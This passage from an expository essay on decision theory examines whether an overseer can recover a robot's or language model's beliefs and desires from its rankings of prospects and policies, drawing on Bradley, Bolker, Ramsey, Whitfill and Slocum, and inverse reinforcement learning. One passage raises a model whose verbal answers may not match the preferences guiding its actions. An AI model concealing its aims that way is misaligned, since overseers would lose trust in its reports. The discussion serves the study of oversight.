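which is equal to the status quo. A robot that ranks this prospect below ⊤ therefore can't have the beliefs and desirabilities in the second description. The table adds the description with c = +1/2.

| | c = −1/2 | c = 0 (original) | c = +1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of R-world, given that the robot goes right | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| "The robot goes right" | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.29 |
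| "If L-world, right, and if R-world, right" | 0 | −0.25 | −0.80 |

The last two rows differ because they weight the worlds differently. In Jeffrey's rule, the value of "the robot goes right" weights each world by its probability given that the robot goes right. The value of the conjunction of conditionals weights each world by its unconditional probability. When c is −1/2, going right is evidence for L-world, where right is the bad path, so "the robot goes right" is worse news than the conjunction. When c is +1/2, going right is evidence for R-world, so "the robot goes right" is better news than the conjunction.

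The overseer could therefore find c by comparing these two prospects. Their desirabilities are equal only when c = 0, so if the robot is indifferent between them, it doesn't treat its path as evidence about the world. If it prefers one, which one it prefers shows which world it takes the right path to indicate.

### Adams' thesis and the logic of conditionals

Bradley needs a different kind of conditional from the truth-functional one taught in elementary logic, where "if f, then g" is true whenever f is false or g is true. On that reading, the conjunction in the table would mean only that the robot goes right, and the comparison would be uninformative.

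Bradley takes the probabilities of conditionals from the philosopher Ernest Adams, who proposed in *The Logic of Conditionals* (1965) that we judge inferences with conditionals by whether they preserve justification instead of truth. Adams' thesis, as Bradley uses it, is that the rational degree of belief in f→g is the conditional probability P(g|f). For example, before a fair die is rolled, "if the number is even, it is a six" should have probability 1/3. The truth-functional reading gives 2/3 because it also counts the sentence as true whenever the number is odd.

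David Lewis showed in 1976 that the thesis can lead to contradictions if conditionals are ordinary propositions. Suppose that "if even, then six" is a proposition and that the thesis still holds after we learn more. The conditional then has probability 1 if we learn that the die shows six and probability 0 if we learn that it doesn't. Averaging over the two cases gives the conditional the same probability as a six, 1/6, but the thesis requires 1/3. Results like this led many philosophers to reject the thesis, and *Tenable conditionals* reports that Joyce called it the most thoroughly refuted thesis in philosophy.

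Bradley keeps the thesis because he thinks it fits how people reason with conditionals and decide when to assert them. He instead gives up the assumption that conditionals obey Boolean logic. His probability function covers propositions and simple conditionals, but it needn't cover a mixed compound such as "the number is a six, and if it is even, it is a six". Lewis's averaging step needs probabilities for such compounds, so it can't be applied.

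In place of a single Boolean algebra, Bradley uses what he calls a conditional algebra. It contains a Boolean algebra of ordinary propositions, along with conditionals and compounds of them. If two conditionals have the same if-clause, we can combine their consequents in the usual way, so "if f, then g" and "if f, then h" together amount to "if f, then g and h". Bradley's theorem uses a Ramsey algebra, which adds two conditions:

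- "If f, then if g, then h" is the same as "if f and g, then h".
- f→⊤ is the same as ⊤, and, as long as f is possible, f→⊥ is the same as ⊥.

The truth-functional conditional violates the second condition, because it makes f→⊥ equivalent to "not f". Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals satisfies the second condition but not the first. The second condition also removes Savage's difficulty with the refreshing swim. In a Ramsey algebra, "if there is no water, there is a refreshing swim" is a contradiction, so the agent doesn't have to rank it.

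Critics have questioned whether the move away from Boolean logic is necessary. Bradley proved in 2000 that no Boolean account of conditionals guarantees Preservation, which says roughly that if f might be true and g can't be, then "if f, then g" can't be true either. Mandelkern and Khoo accept the proof but deny that it counts against standard accounts. In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson instead represent conditionals as sets of counterfactual states.

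This dispute matters less for the robot than it may seem to. The comparison in the table used the probabilities of the two worlds and the desirabilities of three propositions, but no probability for any conditional. Even so, Adams' thesis is hard to separate from the desirability formulas. For a fixed f, the conditionals f→g and f→¬g exclude each other and cover every case. If Jeffrey's averaging rule applies to them, then

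P(f→g)V(f→g) + P(f→¬g)V(f→¬g) = 0.

Substituting (V(fg) − V(f))P(f) for V(f→g), and the matching expression for V(f→¬g), gives

P(f→g) / P(f→¬g) = (V(f) − V(f¬g)) / (V(fg) − V(f)) = P(fg) / P(f¬g),

whenever V(fg) and V(f¬g) differ. The second equality is Jeffrey's rule applied to f. The two conditionals therefore have the odds that Adams' thesis assigns them.

### The six preference axioms

The formulas describe an agent whose probabilities and desirabilities we already have. To obtain both from a ranking, Bradley starts with six axioms. The first two are transitivity and completeness, although he doesn't regard completeness as a requirement of rationality.

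Independence is Bradley's version of Savage's sure-thing principle. Suppose f and g can't both be true. If two conjunctions specify the same outcome when g is true, the agent's preference between them must depend only on the outcomes they specify when f is true. For example, if two delivery plans have the same result when the bridge is out, the robot must compare them by their results when the bridge is standing.

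Under the axiom Preference for Conditionals, the agent prefers "if f, then g" to "if f, then h" exactly when it prefers the proposition fg to the proposition fh. Unlike Savage's postulates, this axiom allows the preference between g and h to reverse when f is false. A person can prefer a bathing suit to a tennis racket if there is water at the picnic, and the racket if there isn't.

The remaining two axioms are Averaging Disjunctions, which is Bolker's averaging axiom, and Averaging Conditionals, which applies the same condition to conjunctions of conditionals. For example, "if L-world, right, and if R-world, right" must rank between being in L-world and going right, worth −1 in the original description, and being in R-world and going right, worth 0.5.

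Bradley's theorem does not use Bolker's impartiality axiom. Bradley regards this as an advantage because he shares Broome's complaint that the axiom's justification relies on expected utility. He instead uses a method of measurement that Ramsey sketched in the 1920s.

### Ramsey's method of measurement

An agent's preference between two gambles depends on both its beliefs and its desires. Ramsey separated them by finding a proposition that the agent considers as likely as not and doesn't care about. Bradley reconstructs this method in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (2004). He calls a proposition p ethically neutral if adding p or ¬p to any other proposition makes no difference to that proposition's value. The result of a coin toss is the usual example.

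Suppose the robot prefers a delivery in one hour to a delivery in five. If it is indifferent between "one hour if heads, five hours if tails" and "five hours if heads, one hour if tails", it must consider heads and tails equally likely. Otherwise it would prefer the gamble that it thinks is more likely to give the one-hour delivery.

The overseer can then use the coin to measure desirability. She assigns 1 to a one-hour delivery and 0 to a five-hour delivery. If the robot is indifferent between a certain three-hour delivery and a coin gamble between one hour and five, the three-hour delivery has desirability 0.5. A delivery that the robot ranks equal to a coin gamble between three hours and five has desirability 0.25, and the overseer can continue until the scale is as fine as she needs.

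She can now measure the robot's probability for a proposition that it does care about, such as f, "the bridge is standing". She finds a prospect Z that the robot values equally with "if f, then g, and if not f, then h", and rearranges the formula for conjunctions:

P(f) = (V(Z) − V(¬fh)) / (V(fg) − V(¬fh)).

For example, suppose fg has desirability 1 and ¬fh has desirability 0. If Z has desirability 0.75, the robot gives probability 0.75 to the bridge standing.

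Ramsey's method can detect differences that reweighting hides in Savage's framework. Insurance contracts couldn't show whether the wife in Tsakas's example values money more if her husband recovers. Ramsey's method would have her compare two prospects that depend on the toss of a fair coin. In the first, he recovers and she gains $10,000 on heads, and he stays paralysed and she gains nothing on tails. The second has the same medical results, but she gains the $10,000 on tails instead. She prefers the first exactly when the money is worth more to her if he recovers. The coin decides whether he recovers, so her opinion of his chances doesn't affect the comparison, but nobody could actually offer her this gamble.

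Bradley distinguishes using such a theorem to justify expected utility from using it to measure beliefs. Ramsey's axioms don't do much to justify the theory, because someone who doubted expected utility would have little reason to accept them. They are more useful as conditions under which beliefs can be measured. An overseer mainly needs to measure the system's beliefs, but to do so she has to assume that the system values gambles roughly as the expected utility formula describes.

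### From sums of values to probabilities

Bradley's 2007 proof uses this method to define addition for values. He groups prospects that the agent ranks equally and calls each group a value. Let p be a neutral proposition with probability one-half. To add the values of X and Y, he looks for a prospect Z such that the agent is indifferent between "if p, then Z" and "if p, then X, and if not p, then Y". The first is worth half as much as Z, because it changes nothing if p is false. The second is worth half of X plus half of Y. Z is therefore worth as much as X and Y together.

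The definition uses only indifference. Bradley shows that the resulting operation has the usual properties of addition: the order of the terms doesn't matter, adding ⊤ changes nothing, and adding the same value to both sides of a comparison preserves it. A theorem by Otto Hölder then applies. Hölder proved that real numbers can represent any ordered collection that has sums and negatives, provided that enough copies of any positive element exceed any other element. The collection's addition becomes ordinary addition, and only the unit is left to choose. Length works the same way, since we can lay rods end to end but have to choose between metres and feet.

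This fixes V up to multiplication by a positive number. To obtain the probability of f, Bradley considers only conditionals that begin "if f". There are now two ways to measure them. One is V(f→g), which comes from the ranking of all prospects, and the other is V(fg) − V(f). Both respect the order and the addition operation, so by Hölder's theorem one must be a constant multiple of the other. Bradley defines P(f) as that constant:

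P(f) = V(f→g) / (V(fg) − V(f)).

The choice of unit cancels, so the probability is unique. Every g with a nonzero denominator gives the same ratio. In the original description of the fork, "if L-world, right" has desirability −0.5, and being in L-world and going right is 1 worse than just being in L-world, so L-world has probability 0.5. The method also fixes the robot's probability that it will go left, which is 0.5 in the original description and 0.4375 when c is −1/2.

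### What the richness assumptions require

The proof works only if the agent ranks enough prospects. Bradley's mitigation condition requires that for any propositions f and g, there is some h such that fh is exactly as desirable as g. Some further circumstance must make f as good as g, however bad f is on average. Bradley admits this assumption is strong, but he says its role is technical and doesn't distort the result. In the 2004 paper he defends the idea by arguing that nothing is good or bad in itself, apart from the circumstances in which we expect it to occur.

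Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, objects specifically to this assumption. He argues that theories get unique probabilities by making implausible demands on the set of prospects. When two propositions lie at opposite ends of a ranking, often no plausible circumstance would make them equally desirable.

Joyce's objection seems strong for some artificial agents. The robot at the fork, as described, violates mitigation because every way of being in L-world and going right has desirability −1. More generally, mitigation rules out a best or worst proposition. If f were the best, every way f could be true would have to be equally good, so no added circumstance could make f as bad as a worse proposition. For example, if a system cares only about its score on a test with a maximum of 100, no further detail can make a score of 100 worse for it. Bradley's defence is more persuasive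 for people, who usually care about many things.

The other assumptions, N1 to N4, concern neutral propositions. N1 requires that for any handful of prospects, there are independent propositions, each as likely as not, that don't affect the agent's attitude to those prospects. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, argues that there may be no ethically neutral propositions and develops theorems that don't need them. Bradley agrees that no proposition is neutral towards every prospect. If an agent wants g, the truth of p affects its attitude to "if p, then g". But N1 is still the easiest richness assumption to accept, because it lets the neutral propositions vary with the prospects, and many systems are probably indifferent to the value of some random bit.

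N2 requires gambles with the same prizes to be equally good whichever neutral proposition of probability one-half decides them. N3 provides the condition on repeated addition in Hölder's theorem. If X and Y are both better than the status quo, X must be better than a sufficiently small chance of Y. This excludes an agent with absolute priorities, such as a robot that would give up any number of fast deliveries for even the smallest chance of preventing an injury. If developers gave a system such a strict rule, no real-valued desirability function could represent its preferences.

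### Whether the theorem assumes unbounded desirability

For any two values, N4 requires the agent to rank a prospect whose value is their sum. For any value, it also requires a prospect whose value is the negative. So unless the agent is indifferent between all prospects, its desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, which matters for comparing Bradley's theorem with Bolker's. Suppose some prospect has desirability 1. Adding that value to itself gives a prospect with desirability 2, and doubling each new value gives 4, 8 and so on. Taking negatives gives prospects with desirabilities −1, −2, −4, −8 and so on.

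The same then holds for ordinary propositions, at least if every prospect is either a proposition or a conjunction of conditionals that cover all cases. The value of such a conjunction is an average of the values of propositions, so it can't exceed the best of them or fall below the worst. But if propositions have unbounded desirability in both directions, Bolker's theorem already gives unique probabilities, provided its other axioms hold. Read literally, Bradley's axioms seem to guarantee unique probabilities only where the agent didn't need to rank conditionals. Joyce also thinks there are compelling reasons, such as the St. Petersburg paradox, for agents not to have unbounded preferences.

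Bradley notes that he could restrict N4 to prospects within certain bounds, but he would then need a much more complicated version of Hölder's theorem, and he doesn't think the extra generality is worth it.

A direct calculation supports his view that unboundedness isn't essential. Suppose the agent values conjunctions of conditionals by the formula and doesn't care how a fair coin lands. Let X be a prospect worth t if the coin lands heads, and let Y be one worth −t if it lands tails. Then "if heads, X, and if tails, Y" has desirability zero. Every other probability-desirability pair that fits the ranking of propositions comes from a Bolker transformation, which leaves the probability of heads at one-half and changes the value of the conjunction to

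½ × at/(1 + ct) − ½ × at/(1 − ct) = −act² / (1 − c²t²).

Since a and t are positive, this is zero only if c is zero. Any other value of c would put the conjunction above or below the status quo, which would contradict the agent's ranking. The argument works however small t is, so modest desirabilities are enough. Conditionals therefore remove an ambiguity that propositions alone would leave. However, the calculation assumes the formula for conjunctions. Bradley derives that formula from his axioms, but he gives the derivation only for the unrestricted N4.

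### Choices and attitudes to conditionals

Bradley's dissertation presents his early theorem as showing that an agent's choices among conditional options are enough to determine its beliefs and desires. He is more cautious in the 2007 paper, where he doubts that we can interpret the ranking as a record of choices, because choice behaviour "will only indirectly reflect" the agent's attitudes to conditional prospects.

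In the fork example, the overseer could find c by learning whether the robot prefers "the robot goes right" to "if L-world, right, and if R-world, right". But the robot would carry out both by taking the right path, so she can't offer them as separate options and watch which one it takes.

Other conditionals describe arrangements that nobody can bring about. Ramsey imagined a subject persuaded that the experimenter had "the power of the Almighty". Jeffrey objected that this would change the beliefs the experimenter wanted to measure. A person who came to think that a coin toss could control tomorrow's weather would no longer have her original opinions about coins or weather.

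Bradley replies that we can ask the subject which of two possibilities she would prefer to be true, and then construct the probabilities from her answers. She doesn't have to believe that anyone could bring about either possibility, and she doesn't have to report a degree of belief, which Ramsey thought people couldn't do reliably. But the method requires language and some ability to reflect on one's preferences. Observing choices requires neither, so that method is, as Bradley points out, "just as applicable to earthworms as to philosophers".

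An overseer could ask a language model such questions, but its answers would be a different kind of evidence from its choices. She would have to assume that the answers match the preferences that guide its actions, and she can't take that for granted if she is investigating the model because she doubts its aims. Policies avoid part of this difficulty because they are conjunctions of conditionals that an agent can carry out.

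## Choices over policies

An overseer can offer the robot at the fork its four policies for responding to the green or red lamp and watch which one it chooses. But even a complete ranking of these policies reveals much less about the robot's beliefs than the theorems of Savage, Bolker and Bradley might suggest, because each theorem also requires the robot to rank things that aren't policies.

### Three ways to fit a policy into a theory

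Huttegger and Rothfus explain in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice* (2021) that Jeffrey's theory treats a policy as the proposition that the agent follows it, and that the agent takes the most desirable policy. But Bolker's theorem also requires the robot to rank bare outcomes, such as "the parcel arrives within an hour", which it can't simply choose, and disjunctions of policies, such as "I always take the short road or I always take the long road".

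An overseer can't offer the robot this disjunction. She could offer to toss a coin between the two policies, but the value of that offer depends on the coin's odds, not on how likely the robot thinks it is to follow each policy, as the value of the disjunction does. If the robot ranks only the four policies and no disjunctions, the averaging axiom has nothing to apply to, and any probabilities for the policies will fit its ranking.

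Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, raises the related worry that Jeffrey's preferences are between objects of desire, not objects of choice. It is obvious that people tend to act in ways that bring about what they want, given what they believe, but much less obvious that they value every proposition at the weighted average of the values of the ways it could come true. Jeffrey's theorem is therefore less help than Savage's for inferring beliefs from behaviour.

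We can instead treat a policy as a Savage act, but only four of the 81 acts at the fork are policies. The others include an act that delivers the parcel in one hour by the short road when the bridge is out. Pivato and Vergopoulos (2018), in *Subjective expected utility with imperfect perception*, object to requiring preferences over impossible acts like this. Their example is a doctor choosing a drug whose effect varies continuously with the patient's blood chemistry. No drug makes the patient's health jump at some exact concentration, so they think it misleading to suppose that the doctor has preferences about such a drug. They prove an expected-utility theorem that covers only feasible, continuous acts and still yields unique probabilities. But the theorem assigns each outcome the same utility in every state, and it requires preferences conditional on each event that the agent can observe.

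We can avoid impossible acts by treating the lamp colours as the states and the roads as the consequences, since the four policies are then all the acts there are. But Savage's P3 requires a robot that prefers the short road to the long one to do so whether the lamp is green or red, and a robot that has any use for the lamp won't satisfy this requirement.

Bradley's approach, the remaining option, treats the policy as "if the lamp is green, I take the short road, and if it is red, I take the long road". His theorem requires neutral propositions, such as the results of coin tosses, and prospects whose values are the sums of other values. It also requires the robot to rank both propositions such as "the lamp is red and I take the long road" and single conditionals such as "if the lamp is green, I take the short road". The robot can't carry out that conditional alone, because it also has to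 do something when the lamp is red.

If the robot doesn't regard its policy as evidence about the lamp, all three treatments can give a policy the same value:

V(π) = Σ P(o)U(o, π(o)).

Here π(o) is the action that policy π prescribes on observation o, and U(o, a) is the robot's expected utility from action a after observing o. The formula does not cover policies whose value on one observation depends on what they prescribe on another.

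### How probabilities and stakes trade off

Choose any positive number k(o) and any number b(o) for each observation. Let Z be the sum of k(o)P(o) over all observations, and define

P′(o) = k(o)P(o)/Z

U′(o, a) = U(o, a)/k(o) + b(o).

Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Under the new description, the value of a policy is

Σ P′(o)U′(o, π(o)) = (1/Z) Σ P(o)U(o, π(o)) + Σ P′(o)b(o).

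The k(o) factors in the probability and the utility cancel. The last sum is the same for every policy, and 1/Z is positive, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. We can also replace P with any distribution Q, as long as neither contains a zero probability, by setting k(o) = Q(o)/P(o), which makes Z = 1.

The stake on an observation is the difference in utility between the right road and the wrong one. For example, suppose the robot's stake is 1 on green and 9 on red, and it expects a green lamp nine days in ten. The table compares this with a description that gives the two colours even odds and a stake of 1.8 each. The wrong road has utility 0 in both descriptions.

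| Policy | Probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, stakes 1 and 9 | Probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, stakes 1.8 and 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Short on green, long on red | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 |
| Always short | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Always long | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Long on green, short on red | 0 | 0 |

An overseer can't tell from this ranking whether the robot has a realistic idea of how often the lamp turns red. The robot may expect red lamps to be rare and care a great deal about them, or expect them every other day and care about them no more than green ones. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) gives the two-state version of this result.

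The robot's choices also don't reveal its beliefs about the bridge, even if we insist that each outcome has the same utility in every state. Suppose a one-hour delivery is worth 10 and a three-hour delivery 6. If a lost parcel is worth −20, stakes of 1 and 9 require the robot to believe the bridge is out with probability 0.1 after a green lamp and about 0.43 after a red one. If a lost parcel is worth −50, the same stakes require probabilities of 0.05 and about 0.22. Bets on the bridge, as used in Savage's theorem, would rule out one of these descriptions, but none of the four policies is such a bet.

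### Counting the free parameters

With n observations, there are n factors k(o). Multiplying them all by the same number doesn't affect the probabilities, since Z is multiplied by that number too. That leaves n − 1 free parameters in the probabilities, as many as in any probability distribution over n observations. The utilities can also change by a common scale factor and by a separate additive constant for each observation.

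Under the Bolker transformation, the probabilities have only one free parameter, c, however many propositions the agent ranks. Reweighting also has one free parameter when the lamp has two colours, but it has nine when there are ten possible observations.

Extreme desirabilities restrict c in the Bolker transformation, and desirabilities unbounded both above and below force c to be zero. Large utilities don't restrict the reweighting factor k(o) in this way, because any utility can be divided by a positive number. Reweighting can also change the relative probability of any two observations, whereas the Bolker transformation preserves relative probabilities among equally desirable propositions.

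As in Savage's setting, reweighting preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities within a single observation, whereas a Bolker transformation usually changes them. So a ranking of policies can show how the robot compares its options on green days without determining how much it cares about those days or how many it expects.

### What randomised policies add

The values in the table depend on the products of probability and stake, 0.9 for each colour. To measure such products, the overseer can use randomised policies, which choose an action on each observation with known chances. Suppose another robot has the same probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, but stakes of 1 and 4.5. Its products are 0.9 on green and 0.45 on red. She offers it these two policies:

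- Take the right road on green with chance t, and the wrong road on red.
- Take the wrong road on green, and the right road on red.

These are worth 0.9t and 0.45, so the robot is indifferent when t is 0.5. The overseer learns that the product for red is half the product for green. With more roads and colours, she can compare the products for every change of action in the same way.

If she can use only policies without randomisation, she learns much less. This robot ranks "right on both" first, then "right on green only", "right on red only" and "wrong on both". It would rank them the same way if its product for red were 0.01 or 0.89, so she can tell only that the product for red is positive and smaller than the one for green. Adding an amber light would let her check whether amber and red together outweigh green, and each further colour would allow more such comparisons. But a finite ranking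 without ties stays the same under small enough changes to the products, so she can't work out their exact ratios from it. Finely graded actions, such as a choice of speed, would help in the same way as randomisation, because she could look for the change on green that exactly offsets a given change on red.

Which policies she allows also matters. If the robot may choose any policy, it will take the best road on green and the best road on red, whatever the relative sizes of the products. Randomising can't improve on this. Its choice then shows which road it prefers on each colour, but not how it trades one colour off against the other. To learn that, she has to withhold the policy that takes the best road on both colours.

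This method assumes the robot believes the stated chances, doesn't care how the randomising device lands, and values a policy in proportion to those chances. It neither assumes nor reveals anything about how likely the robot thinks a red lamp is.

### Prompts as states

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove a theorem that applies this idea to language models. They treat each prompt as a state and each response as an outcome. A language model maps each prompt to a probability distribution over responses, so it is a randomised policy.

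The theorem concerns a ranking of all possible models over a finite set of prompts and a finite set of responses. If the ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies the usual continuity and independence conditions for lotteries, there is a reward function r such that better models have higher values of

Σ π(y|x)r(x, y),

where π(y|x) is the chance that the model gives response y to prompt x, and the sum runs over all prompts and responses. Another reward function r′ gives the same ranking exactly when

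r′(x, y) = a·r(x, y) + b(x)

for some positive number a and some constant b(x) for each prompt.

The uniqueness proof relies on randomisation. Under either reward function, mixing two models in given proportions produces a model whose value is the same mixture of their values, so a model's values under the two functions must be related by a straight line. Whitfill and Slocum then vary the response to one prompt while holding the rest of the model fixed. This shows that the difference r′(x, y) − a·r(x, y) must be a constant, b(x), for every response y to that prompt x.

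The formula contains no probability for prompts. If we write r(x, y) as P(x)U(x, y), we can divide it between the two factors however we like, provided that every prompt keeps a positive probability. A large difference in reward between two responses may mean that the prompt is common or that a bad response to it would be very harmful. The theorem also shows that all pairs of P and U that fit a given ranking of all randomised policies have the same products P(x)U(x, y), up to the common scale and the constants, so reweighting accounts for every such pair.

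Whitfill and Slocum intend the ranking to be the developer's, not the model's. To apply the theorem to a model's preferences, an overseer would need to know how the model ranks whole ways of responding across all prompts, and a log of its responses doesn't contain that ranking. They also note that in this setting, Savage's assumption of state-independent preferences would implausibly mean that the same responses are good whatever the prompt.

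Their main result is about less informative data, consisting only of judgements that one response to a prompt is better than another. They imagine two models that differ on two prompts, with each model better on one. Two developers can agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. The developers would then supply identical data but want different models, so no training method that uses only these data can always choose correctly. For instance, if one model fixes a dangerous medical error and another improves the style of two other answers, counting wins favours the second model.

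Training seems to involve trade-offs like this. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples during a run of direct preference optimisation, a common way of training a model on pairwise judgements. Average loss fell, but loss rose on 27% of the prompts. In another experiment, they asked labellers how much they would pay for the better response. The two models being compared differed on only three prompts, so labellers could also say which model they preferred overall. A method that used the payments favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for the ordinary method. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the payment method favoured the preferred model 92% of the time and the ordinary method 33%. The payments were hypothetical and came from a handful of labellers, but the result supports the claim that judgements within each prompt leave out information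 that matters for comparing models.

Payments help because they use the same unit for every prompt, so the developer can learn the relative sizes of the rewards. But if a labeller would pay a lot to fix an answer, the developer still can't tell whether the labeller expects the question to come up often.

### Policies that change what the agent observes

So far, the robot's policy has had no effect on the lamp. But a system's early actions often affect what it observes later. Research on inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour, covers this case. The agent moves through a series of states, and each move from state s to state s′ by action a earns a reward R(s, a, s′). A discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards.

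*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates Skalse and Abate's theorem that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other. One change is multiplication by a positive number. Another is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. When we add up the discounted rewards along a path, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, potential shaping therefore moves the value of every policy by the same amount, so it has the same role as the constants b(o).

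The third change, which *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward. Suppose a robot that takes the short road delivers its parcel with probability 0.9 and loses it with probability 0.1. We can add 1 to the reward for delivering by the short road and subtract 9 from the reward for losing the parcel there, because 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. If rewards can depend on the road as well as the result, even an overseer who knows what the robot believes can't tell from its choices how much it minds losing a parcel on the short road.

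This theorem assumes that she knows the robot's beliefs about the probability of each new state given the previous state and action. If she wants to discover these beliefs too, reweighting becomes possible again, in a stronger form.

Suppose the robot can request a bridge inspection before it sets out. It thinks the lamp will be red with probability 0.1 if it makes the request and 0.3 if it doesn't. We can instead describe it as giving red a probability of 0.1 in both cases, if we also multiply its utilities for trips without a request by 3 when the lamp is red and by 7/9 when it is green. Every policy keeps the same value, since 0.3 × U = 0.1 × 3U and 0.7 × U = 0.9 × (7/9)U. In the new description, the robot doesn't think its request affects the lamp, but it cares three times as much as in the original about what happens when the lamp is red and it made no request.

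If utilities can depend on the robot's first action, the overseer can't tell from a full ranking of policies whether the robot believes it can influence what it sees. With m possible first actions and n observations after each, the ranking leaves m(n − 1) free parameters in the probabilities.

Tesfatsion (1976), in *Bayes' Theorem" for Utility*, goes further and gives each policy its own probabilities and its own utilities. Each policy θ has a set of "state flows", which are the different situations that might arise if the agent chose it, and its value is

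Σ p(ω|θ)u(ω|θ),

where ω ranges over those state flows. One of Tesfatsion's examples is a seller who orders perishable stock without knowing the demand. The same demand is worth different amounts to the seller depending on the size of the order. The model also has no need for constant acts, or for plans that specify what to do in every possible case.

Tesfatsion gets this flexibility by assuming that the agent ranks policies, and also ranks each policy's state flows by desirability and sets of those flows by likelihood. These extra rankings provide most of the connection between the model and the agent's beliefs. If we had only the ranking of policies, we could give each policy any probabilities and set all of its utilities to a single number that reflected its place in the ranking. The formula would still reproduce the ranking, but we couldn't infer anything about the agent's beliefs from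 it.

Baccelli argues that an agent's influence over events isn't generally enough to reveal its beliefs, in response to suggestions by the economists Jacques Drèze and Edi Karni that it could help. An agent that shifts the odds through effort, as in the earlier example, can still have preferences that satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and the observer then faces the original ambiguity. Baccelli acknowledges that Drèze and Karni know unequal costs of action can cause problems for their approach. For an AI system, those costs may be hard to establish independently, since they are part of the utilities the overseer is trying to recover.

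### Whether an agent can have credences about its own policy

The Jeffrey reading requires the robot to have a credence, or degree of belief, that it will follow each policy. According to Elliott, Savage's theorem can't provide these credences. The theorem assigns probabilities only to collections of states, and each state is compatible with more than one act, so no collection of states is equivalent to "I take the short road". Some philosophers think the theorem shouldn't assign probabilities to acts. Elliott reports Wolfgang Spohn's view that it is absurd for an agent to have probabilities for things it can bring about or not as it pleases. Levi's view is similar, and the idea is often summarised as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

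Spohn's case rests partly on the claim that an agent's credences about its own choices play no role in rational decision-making. An agent deciding between two roads needs to know what each would lead to, but learning that it will probably take the short one doesn't seem to be a reason for or against taking it. A theory of choice therefore doesn't need to include such credences.

Elliott doesn't think this shows that agents lack beliefs about what they will choose. In Savage's theory, an agent's utilities for events are also irrelevant to its choice, because the choice doesn't affect which event occurs, but people plainly prefer some events to others. Elliott adds that he usually chooses drinks with caffeine, so he can be confident that he will do so again, even while he is deciding. Similarly, a robot could use a log of its past trips to estimate which road it was about to take.

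His other argument is that Spohn's view requires a gap in the robot's credences that conditionalisation, the standard rule for updating beliefs, doesn't permit. The view allows the robot to be confident today about which road it will take tomorrow, and confident afterwards about which road it took, but its credence would have to disappear while it was choosing.

The gap would also spread to other propositions, as Spohn himself recognises. Suppose the robot gives an on-time delivery a probability of 0.9 if it takes the short road and 0.4 if it takes the long one. If it also gives an on-time delivery a probability of 0.7 overall, then its probability q of taking the short road must satisfy

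0.9q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.7,

so q is 0.6. If the robot can't have a credence about its road, it can't have an overall credence about being on time either. Spohn accepts this consequence. Elliott finds it implausible and adds that the calculation assumes that the agent's credences obey the probability rules.

Rabinowicz suggests a compromise in which an agent has these credences when it considers itself as an observer would, but can't use them when deliberating. Elliott is open to something like this, and also to the view that rational agents ought not to use such credences when deciding.

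Elliott's arguments seem to show that an agent can have credences about its current choice, but they don't show that its choices reveal those credences. Elliott points out that if we extend Savage's probabilities to cover acts, the agent's preferences between acts don't constrain the extension in any interesting way. The formula for V(π) has the same limitation, because it includes the probabilities of observations but not the probability that the robot will follow π. An overseer could therefore learn the robot's full ranking of policies without learning which one it expected to follow.

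### Plans as conditionals

These credences matter when we decide which proposition a policy corresponds to. We might read each conditional in "short on green, long on red" truth-functionally. The corresponding proposition is then true if the lamp is green and the robot takes the short road, or if the lamp is red and it takes the long road. On this reading, the policy's value depends on how likely the robot thinks it is to take each road.

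Suppose that green and red are equally likely. On green, the short road is worth 10 and the long road 8. On red, the long road is worth 3 and the short road 1. The robot also expects, perhaps from habit, to take the long road on 90% of days of either colour. The joint probabilities are then 0.05 for green and short, 0.45 for green and long, 0.45 for red and long, and 0.05 for red and short. By Jeffrey's averaging rule, "short on green, long on red" is worth

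(0.05 × 10 + 0.45 × 3) / 0.5 = 3.7,

while "long on green, short on red" is worth

(0.45 × 8 + 0.05 × 1) / 0.5 = 7.3.

The robot prefers the second policy, even though it prescribes the worse road for both colours of the lamp, because behaviour that fits this policy would be good evidence that the lamp is green. Once the robot sees the lamp, its preference reverses.

Huttegger and Rothfus discuss this problem in terms of dynamic consistency. An agent is dynamically consistent if any plan it finds acceptable at the outset stays acceptable at every later point it can reach by following the plan. An agent without this property may pay to commit itself to a plan that it foresees it would otherwise abandon. Rothfus had shown earlier that an agent that maximises desirability can be dynamically inconsistent if plans contain truth-functional conditionals. Huttegger and Rothfus show that Bradley's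 conditionals prevent this inconsistency.

They rely on two of Bradley's principles. The Indicative Property is the same condition as Preference for Conditionals, which makes the ranking of "if f, then g" and "if f, then h" match that of fg and fh. Additivity says that if a set of if-clauses covers every case without overlap, the value of the whole conjunction is the sum of the values of its conditionals. Now take a plan that is best before the agent makes an observation:

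1. By Additivity, each conditional in the plan must be at least as good as any alternative with the same if-clause. Otherwise, swapping in the better conditional would improve the plan.
2. By the Indicative Property, making the observation and continuing with the plan is then at least as desirable as making it and doing anything else.
3. Subtracting the desirability of the observation from both sides gives the desirabilities that the agent will have after making it, assuming that it updates by conditionalisation. The plan is therefore still best.

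In the example, each policy is now worth the average of its two results, since the colours are equally likely. "Short on green, long on red" is worth 6.5 and "long on green, short on red" is worth 4.5, so the robot has no reason to change its mind when it sees the lamp.

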